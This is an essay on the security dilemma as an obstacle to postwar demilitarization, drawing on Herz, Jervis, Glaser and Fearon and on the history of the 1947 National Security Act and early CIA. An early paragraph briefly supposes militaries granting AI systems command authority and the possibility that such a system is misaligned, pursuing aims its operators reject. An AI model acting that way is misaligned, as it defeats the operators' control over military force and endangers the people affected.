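# Continuing rivalry and the security dilemma as obstacles to demilitarizing after a war

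## The security dilemma at the end of a war

Demilitarizing after a war means undoing what a state built up to fight it. The state cuts its forces by sending soldiers home and scrapping or storing weapons. It dissolves wartime bodies such as joint commands, intelligence services and planning boards. It also returns wartime powers, such as a commander's freedom to act without approval or a ministry's control over industry, to those who held them before. A government can do one of these and neglect the others. The United States sent most of its soldiers home after 1945 but made several wartime bodies permanent in the National Security Act of 1947.

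Habit, careers and contracts slow demilitarizing from inside a state. A rival is also usually still armed when the war ends, which would be an obstacle even if nobody at home gained anything from a large army. A government that disarms first may be at the rival's mercy, but if it waits, the rival has a reason to wait too. This is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe, even if none of them wants to attack.

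In future wars, states may grant AI command, which is authority for an AI system to order military action without a human deciding each order. When the war ended, a government that had done so would have to judge whether a rival with AI command would give it up too. If the government doubted its own AI, it would also have to consider that the system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its operators did not intend and would not accept.

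### Herz and Jervis on the dilemma

The term "security dilemma" goes back to Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Herz started from anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority stands above the states. Groups under anarchy fear attack, so they gather power. This makes other groups less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since nobody can ever feel entirely secure, the cycle repeats. Herz thought that human societies had faced this dilemma throughout history, and that the world of his time, divided into two blocs with atomic weapons, was an extreme case.

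Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why the security dilemma is worse between states than between neighbors. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a state that builds a navy to keep its shipping lanes open can also use it to raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis called this position half correct, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to German trade and colonies in any quarrel.

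Herz seems to treat the dilemma as a constant of political life. Jervis asked what makes it stronger or weaker and gave most weight to two variables.

### Offense, defense and four situations

The offense-defense balance is whether attacking or defending is easier with the weapons and forces of the time. If a dollar of defense more than offsets a dollar of attack forces, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, so the arms race gradually subsides. The balance also affects crises, because a government that expects war has a reason to start it if striking first brings a large advantage.

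The other variable is whether an observer can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Fixed forts are clearly defensive because they cannot be moved into a neighbor's territory, but most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks between the world wars, held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Defensive weapons can also make an attack possible. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield. Even so, most delegations at the interwar talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker. Where the difference is visible, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and it gets warning if a rival starts buying offensive weapons.

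Jervis combined the two variables into four situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack forces look like defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | The dilemma exists, but several states can be reasonably safe at once. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
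| **Attack forces look different** | No dilemma, since a peaceful state can choose arms that threaten nobody. Aggression may still succeed, though the preparations give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy attack forces, and aggressors show themselves by buying them. |

Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can do as much damage as the balance itself. European governments in 1914 expected a short, decisive war, but machine guns and trenches prevented one. Stephen Van Evera argued in 1984 that this mistaken faith in the offensive encouraged them to fight, an argument Glaser (2024) retells in the Foreign Affairs essay *Fear Factor*. Jervis even said that the doubly stable world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if decision makers had understood their own technology. This is in tension with his remark a few pages earlier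 that, for most of the years between 1871 and 1914, nobody could have distinguished the forces for holding territory from the forces for taking it.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and tests the claim on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. Critics reply that he includes so much in the offense-defense balance, such as doctrine, geography and diplomacy, that the claim is nearly a tautology. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reports this complaint and several others. Critics also say that weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, that states misjudge the balance, and that the theory has failed tests against the frequency of wars and the outcomes of battles. He finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but advises scholars to stop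 looking for a single definition of the balance. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, challenge the theory with a formal model in which two states choose their arms and then decide whether to attack. They find that welfare first falls and then rises as offensive advantage grows. States do best when defense is very strong and worst somewhere in the middle, so a small shift toward defense may not help them.

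The two variables are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a particular rivalry than as quantities to measure. At the end of a war, the answers tend to be discouraging. A victorious army has just shown that it can advance, and it often stands on foreign soil. It looks much the same to a neighbor whether its government plans to withdraw it or keep it there.

### A frightened rival or an aggressor

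A rival's refusal to disarm has two common interpretations. In the spiral model, each state arms out of fear and takes the other's arms as a threat, so hostility grows although neither wanted it. In the deterrence model, one side is an aggressor that restraint would embolden. The two models lead to nearly opposite advice. Glaser's *Fear Factor* gives the standard prescription against a "greedy" state as deterrence, which means building up military advantages and communicating resolve. Against an insecure state, the same measures may feed the fear that made it refuse to disarm.

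A rival's response to restraint is evidence of whether it is insecure or aggressive. According to Jervis, an insecure state will reduce its arms if others conciliate it and reply in kind if they confront it. The deterrence model predicts that an aggressor will accept a concession and keep pressing, but that firmness will restrain it. The arms a rival acquires are also evidence of its aims. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain answered that German forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what further arms could be for.

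Such inferences often go wrong, because governments underestimate how threatening they look. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing "when no man pursueth". On that reasoning, any Soviet objection was proof of guilt and never evidence of fear. British governments made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis judged their policy well designed for a Germany that accepted the existing order, but disastrous because Germany did not accept it.

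In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) objects to the idea that uncertain states should assume the worst. If an action gives no new information about a rival's motives, a rational government should not change its estimate of them. An action is evidence of aggression only if an aggressor would be more likely to take it than a frightened state would. Keeping a wartime army in the first year of peace reveals very little, because both kinds of state would do it. Developing new means of attack after the old enemy has surrendered reveals more, as does refusing a reciprocal cut that inspectors could check.

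Schlesinger (1967), in *Origins of the Cold War*, sets out two accounts of the break between Washington and Moscow. In one, Russian imperialism and Leninist zeal combined to produce a relentless drive for domination. The revisionists instead pointed to a change in American policy after Franklin Roosevelt's death. Historians can disagree about such accounts for decades, even with the archives open, but governments in 1945 had to choose between similar interpretations within months and with far less evidence.

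### Why peace does not end the problem

Allies at war have little reason to fear each other's armies. Jervis observes that a state welcomes an increase in another's power when it sees the other as a likely ally, and after Hitler's rise Britain and France each felt safer as the other armed. Victory removes the common enemy, and fear holds coalitions together better than hope of gain does. The winners also quarrel over the spoils. Three of the coalitions against Napoleon dissolved even before his defeat, partly because the members wanted different things and each preferred that the others do the fighting. After the war, each former ally may be the strongest armed power the other can see, and it might now use the same forces against the other.

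Jervis doubts that the victors can solve this problem by promising to disarm, because such promises may not last. Even a government wholly committed to the existing order cannot bind its successors, and a new leader or opportunity may make a satisfied state dissatisfied.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that promises can fail even when states understand each other perfectly and have no hidden motives or changes of heart. He calls this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would like falls through because neither can bind itself to keep its word later. In his example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone.

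Suppose, for example, that two states dispute something worth 1, that whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and that a war costs each of them the equivalent of 0.1. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 to either state, so each will keep the peace only if the settlement gives it at least 0.6. No settlement can do this for both, because their shares would have to add up to 1.2. An even split would give each state 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it could expect if both attacked at once with equal chances, but it would not hold because either could expect more by attacking first. In general, if F is a state's chance of winning when it strikes first, S its chance when it strikes second, and *a* and *b* the two sides' costs of war, no settlement is self-enforcing if F − S is greater than *a* + *b*.

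Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. Even in July 1914, he notes, leaders did not think that one side would always want to attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. More often, such advantages narrow the range of workable bargains and so make other causes of war harder to contain. He considers preventive war, which a state fights because it expects to be weaker later, more important in practice. A declining state may accept today's terms but know that the rising state will demand more later. The rising state would promise restraint to avoid a war now, but the declining state cannot rely on that promise because the rising state will later be strong enough to break it.

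Disarming poses the same problem, except that the state causes its own decline. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A state that gives up an army or a weapon also gives its rival bargaining power, and the rival cannot credibly promise not to use that power.

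Two arguments favor cutting forces in stages. Powell (2006) traces Fearon's several commitment problems to one mechanism, large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power. Jervis had recommended breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it has not. A government can discharge a tenth of its soldiers, but some wartime capabilities, such as a command authority or a secret weapon design, are harder to give up gradually.

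### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and measure nothing real. Two states come out of a war, each with a capability that it can keep or revoke. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs to one of the states are these, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Rival revokes | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **State revokes** | 4 | 0 |
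| **State keeps** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

The cell with two numbers shows the value of being the only state still armed, and this value determines which game the two states are in. If it is 3, mutual revocation is the best outcome for both, and they are in an assurance game. This is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will eat well if they all hold their posts around a stag but will lose it if one runs off after a rabbit. If the value is 5, each state would rather be the only one armed than have both disarm, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

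Let *p* be the probability that the rival revokes. In the assurance game, revoking has an average payoff of 4*p*, and keeping has an average payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Revoking is therefore better only if *p* is above 2/3. A state that thinks the rival has a 60 percent chance of revoking will keep its capability, even though it expects that the rival will probably revoke and both states would prefer that both do. The rival may keep its capability for the same reason.

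In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival revokes with probability *p*, the state's expected payoff is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, from keeping and 4*p* from revoking. Keeping is better for every value of *p*. Even if the state is certain that the rival will revoke, it gets 5 by keeping and 4 by revoking.

Officials sometimes rank outcomes in this way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did. It concluded in favor of building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build one.

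The 2/3 threshold depends on the payoffs. Jervis lists changes that make cooperation more likely, and either of two would lower the threshold to 1/2. A state that revokes alone might get 1 instead of 0, because it has good natural defenses or time to rearm. Or mutual keeping might be worth 1 instead of 2, because the arms race costs more. Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars show the effect of vulnerability. Britain, an island with a stable government, could wait until an adversary had made its intentions plain. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait. Metternich, its chief minister, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states, a doctrine the British rejected.

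Fearon objects to the assurance game. If coordination were the only difficulty, two governments could talk and settle on the outcome both prefer, and he finds it farfetched that so few states would fail at this. The objection is a good one, but talk cannot settle which game the rival is playing. A state with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would also say that it wanted mutual revocation, since it gains most if the other side believes it and disarms. Suppose a state believes there is a probability *q* that its rival has such payoffs. That kind of rival always keeps, so the probability of revocation is at most 1 − *q*. Once *q* reaches 1/3, revoking no longer pays, even if every honest rival would certainly revoke, and this is enough to stop disarmament between two states that may both want it.

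Suspicion can also change a state's own preferences. Glaser notes that a state that wants only security has stag hunt preferences toward others like itself. When it faces a greedy adversary, it begins to see value in gaining an advantage for the sake of safety, and its preferences become those of a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can resolve the prisoner's dilemma in some conditions. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each revokes for as long as the other does but keeps forever after one breach. A state that honors the arrangement gets 4 a year, while a state that cheats gets 5 once and 2 a year from then on. A state does better by honoring the arrangement if it values each coming year at more than a third of the year before, which is not a demanding condition. But the arrangement depends on the cheated state surviving to punish the cheat. It would not work for Fearon's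 gunslingers, because the first breach leaves one of them dead. Repetition also gives no protection where a single breach could be decisive, as it could with some weapons.

Inspection directly affects the probability *p*. Jervis cautions that even a perfect system cannot guarantee that a rival will not later develop aggressive aims and the means to act on them. But inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning, and in the assurance game that may be enough to move both sides past the threshold.

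### How severe the dilemma is

Scholars who accept this logic still disagree about how strongly it constrains states. Glaser argues that the severity of the security dilemma varies across place and time. Anarchy is constant, but the offense-defense balance and the visibility of attack forces vary, so in some conditions states can all be highly secure and do better by cooperating than by competing. On this view, a government at the end of a war should find out which conditions it faces before deciding which forces to keep.

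In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma, and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. He bases this on the logic of the two theories and on the historical record from 1871 to 1990. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) likewise treats great power competition as endemic to the modern system of industrialized states.

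Glaser and Rosato disagree less in practice than their summaries suggest. Rosato allows that great powers can compete more or less intensely, and intensity is most of what matters for demilitarizing. A state can cut an army of millions to a fraction of its wartime size and still be competing. But if Rosato is right, rivals can't be expected to stop seeking an advantage once they have disarmed, so an agreement would have to survive their continued competition.

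Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, asks whether a peaceful state can prove that it is peaceful. To do so, it must usually make itself more vulnerable to a possible aggressor. Montgomery argues that this is no easier in the doubly stable situation, where defense has the advantage and offensive forces can be told apart from defensive ones, although many theorists had expected it to be easiest there. When defense has the advantage, even aggressive states buy defensive arms, so buying them isn't evidence of peaceful motives. And since a well-defended state can give up a lot with little risk, only a very large concession reveals its motives. He concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither attack nor defense has the advantage. His cases are the Anglo-German naval race,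 Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies.

Montgomery's conditions for reassurance are hard to meet, but states do not always need reassurance. Where defense is strong enough, a government can cut its forces even if it is unsure what its rival wants, because a wrong guess would not be fatal. Demilitarizing is hard when a wrong guess would be fatal and a government can convince its rival of its good intentions only by giving up what protects it if it guesses wrong.

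## The National Security Act of 1947: wartime bodies made permanent

By December 1945 the United States was discharging 1.5 million service members a month, and in 1947 it let conscription lapse. Yet in July 1947 Congress passed the National Security Act, which gave a permanent legal basis to most of the bodies that had directed those forces during the war. The bodies that the Act created or confirmed became the core of the national security state, the military, intelligence and planning organizations that the United States kept in peacetime.

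In a message to Congress of 19 December 1945, President Harry Truman warned that some wartime arrangements would expire if Congress did nothing (Truman Library 1945). Presidents had reorganized the War and Navy Departments under temporary war powers, and when those powers lapsed the departments would return to their prewar form. Truman thought this would be "a grievous mistake". Warner, a member of the CIA's history staff, writes in *Salvage and Liquidation* that a wartime law also required the White House to seek a specific appropriation for any new agency that operated for more than twelve months. Inaction therefore favored demilitarizing in 1945, and officials who wanted wartime bodies to survive had to argue for them. Their arguments are evidence of how much the Soviet Union influenced the outcome.

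### What each body replaced

In *The National Security Act of 1947* (1947), the U.S. Congress declared its intent to provide "a comprehensive program for the future security of the United States". It wanted to give the Army, the Navy and a new Air Force unified direction under civilian control, "but not to merge them". That phrase reflects the Navy's success in its hard fight against a merger.

| Body in the 1947 Act | Wartime or interim predecessor | What changed |
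|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same committee, which grew out of the older Joint Board in early 1942 | It gained a legal basis, fixed duties and a joint staff. |
| National Security Council | State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee | Coordination moved up to the president and cabinet secretaries. |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Office of Strategic Services, then the Central Intelligence Group | An agency with its own statute replaced a group of borrowed staff. |
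| National Security Resources Board | Mobilization agencies such as the War Production Board | The new board planned for mobilization but did not run industry. |
| Munitions Board | Joint Army and Navy Munitions Board | The old board's staff and records passed to a new one under the Secretary of Defense. |
| Research and Development Board | Joint Research and Development Board | Staff and records passed to the new board in the same way. |
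| United States Air Force | Army Air Forces | The air arm became a separate service with its own department. |
| National Military Establishment | None in Washington | A Secretary of Defense presided over three service departments. |

The United States entered the war with no working organization for coordinating Army and Navy operations at the highest level, so Roosevelt brought the service chiefs together in a committee, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Keiser, 1982, *The US Marine Corps and Defense Unification 1944-47*). In his 1945 message, Truman called the committee an "expedient." It depended on voluntary cooperation, which he expected to become harder in peacetime, when the services would compete for smaller budgets. Congress nevertheless kept the committee form. It limited the Joint Staff to one hundred officers and required its director to be junior to all the chiefs. Senator Edward Robertson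 still worried that the staff was the "germ" of a great national general staff (Mabee, 2010, *Historical Institutionalism and Foreign Policy Analysis*).

According to an essay in The American Interest, the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee had brought diplomats and the military together, but not at the highest level. The president sat on the National Security Council with the secretaries of state, defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and the chairman of the Resources Board. The Council could only advise him. It had a small staff under a civilian executive secretary, and the Act made no provision for a national security advisor.

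Congress created the National Security Resources Board to continue wartime economic planning, but without the wartime power to tell companies what to make. The board was to advise the president on how to use manpower, factories and raw materials if another war came, what reserves of strategic materials to hold, and whether to relocate essential industries. Judged by the three parts of demilitarizing, the American record in 1947 was mixed. The government had cut its forces and given up much of its control over the economy, but it had kept or rebuilt the bodies that planned and directed war.

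The position of Secretary of Defense was new. During the war the United States had put the land, sea and air forces in each theater under a single commander, but Truman complained that Washington never had comparable unity. The 1947 Act only partly unified the services. The Army, Navy and Air Force remained executive departments, and their secretaries kept every power that the Act did not expressly give to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Defense could appoint three special assistants but could not establish a military staff. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 8 of 1949* (1949), Truman said that the Act had failed to provide a "fully responsible official" with enough authority for the job.

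Truman signed amendments on 10 August 1949 that turned the National Military Establishment into the Department of Defense. Under *The National Security Act of 1947 as amended by Public Law 216* (1949), the three services lost their status as executive departments, and their secretaries lost their seats on the National Security Council. The Secretary of Defense gained a deputy, three assistant secretaries and general authority over the department. Congress had long feared a single chief of staff over the armed forces, and it explicitly ruled one out. On paper, civilian direction of the military was now more centralized than during the war.

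### The end of the OSS and the origin of the CIA

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS) was the wartime agency for espionage, covert operations and intelligence analysis. Its head, Major General William Donovan, wanted a peacetime successor, and on 18 November 1944 he sent Roosevelt a plan for a central intelligence service that would answer directly to the president. According to the State Department's documentary history of the period, the Army and Navy objected, and by the end of the year the intelligence staff of the Joint Chiefs had a rival plan for a central agency under a board that included the secretaries of state, war and the navy. In February 1945 two newspapers published both plans, and the Joint Chiefs withdrew theirs in the controversy that followed.

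Much of the opposition came from fear of a secret service at home. Colonel Richard Park, an aide whom Roosevelt had asked to investigate the OSS, reported that Donovan's proposal had "all the earmarks of a Gestapo system". Truman received the report at about the time he took office. In May 1945, while discussing American intelligence work in Latin America, he told his budget director that he was "very much against building up a gestapo". Congress regarded the OSS as one of many temporary war agencies, and many OSS personnel served in guerrilla, commando and propaganda units with no obvious peacetime use.

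Truman abolished the OSS in *Executive Order 9621* (1945), issued on 20 September and effective 1 October. He sent its research branch to the State Department and the rest to the War Department, which was to receive its part "for salvage and liquidation", as a Budget Bureau official put it. But Truman wrote in his *Letter from Truman to Donovan* (1945) that the government should conserve the resources and skills that were "vital to our peacetime purposes". TIME reported that the OSS had lost its identity but survived.

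Warner writes that John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war and a friend of Donovan's, interpreted the president's order as broadly as he could. On 26 September, McCloy told Brigadier General John Magruder, Donovan's deputy for intelligence, to preserve the espionage and counterespionage branches "as a going operation" under a new name, the Strategic Services Unit. The Secretary of War confirmed the instruction the next day. When congressional staff asked why the War Department suddenly needed a second intelligence service, Magruder replied that he had no orders to liquidate the OSS, except for functions with no peacetime use.

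The unit survived, but in poor condition. Its executive officer later recalled that he had to discharge thousands of people and that intelligence collection "more or less came to a standstill". In October the House of Representatives voted to cut $2 million from the money that the unit shared with the former research branch, and the administration took several weeks to reverse the decision. Experienced people left because they did not know whether the unit had a future. By December the War Department seemed more willing to compromise over a permanent service, perhaps because it could see this loss more clearly than the other departments could.

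Meanwhile the departments argued over who would control the permanent service. Truman had asked the State Department to take the lead, but its offices could not agree on a plan. J. Edgar Hoover proposed that the Federal Bureau of Investigation run intelligence worldwide. The Army and Navy returned to the Joint Chiefs' plan of 1944. The deadlock lasted until January 1946, when the secretary of state accepted a version of the military plan. A draft presidential directive of 12 January would have established a Central Intelligence Agency. By 18 January the drafters had reduced this to a Central Intelligence Group, staffed by people on loan from the departments. Truman signed the directive on 22 January.

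The Group had no budget of its own and no basis in statute, but its directive authorized it to perform "services of common concern" for the existing intelligence agencies. The phrase was a euphemism that covered espionage. In the Joint Chiefs' plan it had explicitly included "the direct procurement of intelligence", but the drafters of the directive quietly left those words out. From the summer of 1946 the small Group absorbed the much larger Strategic Services Unit, whose work passed to an Office of Special Operations, according to another volume of the State Department's history. The 1947 Act transferred the Group's personnel, property and records to the CIA and repeated the phrase "services of common concern". Congress also denied the agency any police or internal-security functions, which answered the charge that had hurt Donovan's plan.

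Warner's evidence suggests that only part of the OSS ended, although some writers treat its end as a blunder that Truman tacitly corrected by approving the CIA. The guerrilla units disbanded and the analysts moved to another department, but the core of the espionage service passed intact from one organization to the next. The government could rebuild a central service within two years because McCloy and Magruder had kept that core together. The Soviet Union is not prominent among the reasons these officials gave. Truman wanted to bring together information that the departments had kept from one another, and he believed that doing so earlier might have prevented the attack on Pearl Harbor.

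### The proposals and the break with Moscow

Most of the proposals to keep these wartime bodies predate the break between the American and Soviet governments, which suggests that rivalry with Moscow was not the original motive. The break developed in 1946 and 1947. The diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" on Soviet conduct in February 1946, and Truman announced the Truman Doctrine, his policy of aiding states under communist pressure, in March 1947.

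A committee of the House of Representatives held hearings on a single military department from 24 April to 19 May 1944. They ended less than three weeks before the Normandy landings, when the Soviet Union was an ally. According to Keiser, the War Department arrived with a finished plan, based on an earlier proposal by General George Marshall, for one secretary over the Army, Navy and Air Force and a common supply service. Drawing on the experience of the 1920s, Representative James Wadsworth expected severe budget cuts and extreme demobilization after this war too. He thought the services could justify an adequate force only if they stopped duplicating one another's work. The committee decided it was the wrong time for legislation. A special committee of the Joint Chiefs then interviewed eighty officers and, in April 1945, also recommended a single department, although its senior member,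 Admiral J. O. Richardson, dissented.

The Navy needed an alternative to a merger, so its secretary, James Forrestal, commissioned a study from Ferdinand Eberstadt. Eberstadt reported in September 1945 and proposed separate departments for the Army, Navy and Air Force, "tied in at the top by a National Security Council", in the words of TIME's *Army Navy Merger Down to Planning*. The Council therefore originated partly as the Navy's way of offering coordination without a merger.

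Truman's message of December 1945 did not name the Soviet Union. He based his argument on the surprise attack of 1941, which two independent services had faced with no habit of working together, and he spoke only of a "future potential aggressor". The omission is weak evidence that he did not have the Soviet Union in mind. His secretary of state was in Moscow for talks that same week, and a president would hardly have publicly called the host government a likely enemy.

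The negotiations between the services are better evidence. By 31 May 1946 the secretaries of war and the Navy had agreed on eight points, which Truman listed in his *Letter to the Secretaries of War and Navy on Unification* (1946). They included the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a Central Intelligence Agency, a National Security Resources Board and a Council of Common Defense. The secretaries still disagreed about whether to have a single department, whether the Air Force should be a separate service, who should fly land-based patrol aircraft and what the Marine Corps was for. The services did not settle on a plan until January 1947, when Truman announced their agreement in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1947), and Congress took another six months to pass the Act. The argument over the Navy's aircraft and the Marines continued even as relations with Moscow deteriorated.

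These dates are evidence against the claim that the bodies were originally created because of rivalry with the Soviet Union. They do not rule out a more general fear of attack, of the kind Herz described. Truman told Congress to assume that the next war would come "much more suddenly than the last" and would strike directly at the United States. This was a belief about the offense-defense balance. If an attacker could do decisive damage within days, a government had to build the organization to fight a war before it began, whoever the enemy might be. Truman also assured Congress that "No nation now doubts the good will of the United States". Like the officials Jervis described, he overlooked how threatening his own country could look, as the only state with atomic bombs, when it sought permanent readiness.

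### How historians explain the Act

Scholars disagree about which of these pressures mattered most. In *Creating the National Security State*, Stuart (2008) shows how disputes over the lessons of Pearl Harbor and the war shaped the debates that led to the law, and he calls the resulting institutions the "Pearl Harbor system". The congressional debates support his account, as the bill's supporters often repeated "Remember Pearl Harbor!" to argue for better intelligence, cooperation between the services and permanent readiness.

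Amy Zegart's 1999 study of the same agencies puts more weight on bargaining between departments. In a passage that Mabee quotes, she accepts that international events may have raised the question of unification but argues that "only domestic political wrangling explains how it was settled". In her account, the agencies were compromises between officials protecting their own organizations, so nobody designed them to work as well as possible.

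Keiser's history contains much evidence for this view, although he wrote earlier and for a different purpose. The War Department had opposed unification between the wars but reversed its position as early as 1941. By then the Army's air arm seemed likely to become independent, and a single department would limit the inevitable competition for money. The Marines thought they were fighting for their existence. A biographer of Admiral Ernest King reports that Marshall said, in front of King's Marine adviser, that he would "see that the Marines never win another war". In his *Forrestal Testimony* (1947), Forrestal insisted that no plan should destroy the "morale and autonomy of the Navy". The final Act spelled out the functions of the Marine Corps and naval aviation, and the 1949 amendments barred the Secretary of Defense from transferring or abolishing the services' combat functions.

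Bargaining explains the bodies' odd shape better than their timing, because the departments had been competing for decades. In 1919 Franklin Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official, proposed a joint planning body for the State, War and Navy Departments, but his letter was misaddressed and apparently never opened. In 1932 the House narrowly rejected a bill, which supporters had presented as a way to save money, to create a department similar to the later Defense Department. Mabee argues that reform needed an outside shock. The war and Pearl Harbor provided a "critical juncture", a moment when old arrangements weaken and a new path becomes possible, and the growing Soviet threat reinforced it. He also credits the experience of total war, a new view of what security required, and the success of civilian agencies in running the war economy. With so many causes and only one case, it is hard to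 tell which ones were necessary. Comparison with the 1920s helps little, because the United States had not then recently suffered a surprise attack on its territory and had no rival as strong as the Soviet Union.

Michael Hogan examines the ideas that made the Act acceptable. Americans had long been hostile to standing armies, foreign alliances and central power, and Hogan describes how a new "national security ideology" challenged that tradition after the war. Melvyn Leffler has stressed geopolitics. In a 1984 article he argued that American officials already had a very broad idea of security when the war ended, which included overseas bases and a favorable balance of power in Europe and Asia. On this view, they could regard Soviet gains as dangerous without expecting a Soviet attack. If Leffler is right, whether a measure came before or after the break with Moscow is too simple a test,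 because the ambitions that contributed to the break already existed in 1945.

The Soviet threat only partly explains why these wartime bodies became permanent. In May 1946 the War and Navy Departments, which disagreed bitterly about merger, agreed that the Joint Chiefs, a central intelligence agency and a mobilization board should continue in peacetime. They would probably have obtained some version of all three even if relations with Moscow had remained tolerable. It is much less certain that Congress would have given those bodies large budgets or wide powers. Congress passed the bill only months after the Truman Doctrine, and fear of the Soviet Union may have helped it overcome resistance from senators who worried about militarism.

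### Why the bodies lasted

Within a few years, the National Security Council had outlived the reasons for creating it. Truman had opposed the council. According to *The National Security Act Turns 70* (Inboden, 2017), he feared it would undermine his authority and turn the presidency into something like a parliamentary cabinet, in which the majority decided. Forrestal had wanted a council partly to discipline presidents, because Roosevelt's improvised decisions had frustrated him during the war. Truman chaired its first meeting, told the members they were there only to advise him, and stayed away for most of the following year.

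Later presidents found the Council useful for the opposite purpose. Its staff worked in the White House, its principal adviser did not need Senate confirmation, and by the 1960s it gave the president a way to direct foreign policy without relying on the State Department. Mabee identifies two mechanisms that kept it in place. Other departments had learned to work through the Council, which gave them reasons to continue. The Council also shifted power toward the president, and no president wanted to give that power back. Neither mechanism requires a foreign rival, although a long confrontation gave presidents many more occasions to use the Council.

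Rivalry had a more direct effect on the CIA. In 1947 the agency's stated job was mainly to coordinate and evaluate intelligence, but the Act also allowed the Council to assign it "other functions and duties". The Council used this clause in late 1947 and again in 1948 to authorize covert action abroad against Soviet influence. The State Department had declined the task, and the agency's director was reluctant to accept it. The Council's directives were already in force before the 1949 legislation to which Inboden attributes the expansion, and the amendments of that August did not change the agency's section of the Act. The idea of a central intelligence agency predated the Cold War, but the Cold War turned a coordinating body into one that conducted secret operations in peacetime.

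Rivalry was not enough to preserve every body in the Act. In 1953, at the height of the Cold War, President Dwight Eisenhower abolished the National Security Resources Board, the Munitions Board and the Research and Development Board and moved their work to other offices. The government still planned for mobilization and weapons research but no longer needed these boards to do so. The National Security Council, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs had become harder to replace because presidents and commanders used them in their daily work.

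The Act also made the wartime arrangements continue by default, whereas in 1945 they would have lapsed unless Congress acted to keep them. Opponents of a peacetime military establishment now had to win a new political fight to end them. Their chances became much worse when the draft returned in 1948 and the Korean War began in 1950, because the permanent bodies then had a large and growing military to direct.

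## The American build-up of 1948 to 1953 and what outlived the Cold War

The U.S. armed forces kept shrinking in the eleven months after Truman signed the National Security Act in July 1947. The Act did not give the United States a large standing force. The figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans* (2003). They are for fiscal years, which then ended on 30 June, and the dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

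| Fiscal year | Defense spending (billion dollars) | Share of GDP (percent) | Active-duty troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.0 | 37.5 | 12,055,900 |
| 1946 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 3,024,900 |
| 1947 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1,582,100 |
| 1948 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 1,444,300 |
| 1949 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 1,613,700 |
| 1950 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 1,459,500 |
| 1951 | 23.6 | 7.3 | 3,249,400 |
| 1952 | 46.1 | 13.2 | 3,635,900 |
| 1953 | 52.8 | 14.2 | 3,555,100 |
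| 1954 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 3,302,100 |

American troop numbers reached their low point in 1948, when the new bodies had been at work for most of a year, and rose sharply only after June 1950. Even in 1948, the United States had more than four times as many troops as in 1939. *The Formative Years*, an official Department of Defense history, attributes this to the occupation of Germany and Japan and to a growing belief that new threats required permanent readiness.

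### The draft lapses and returns

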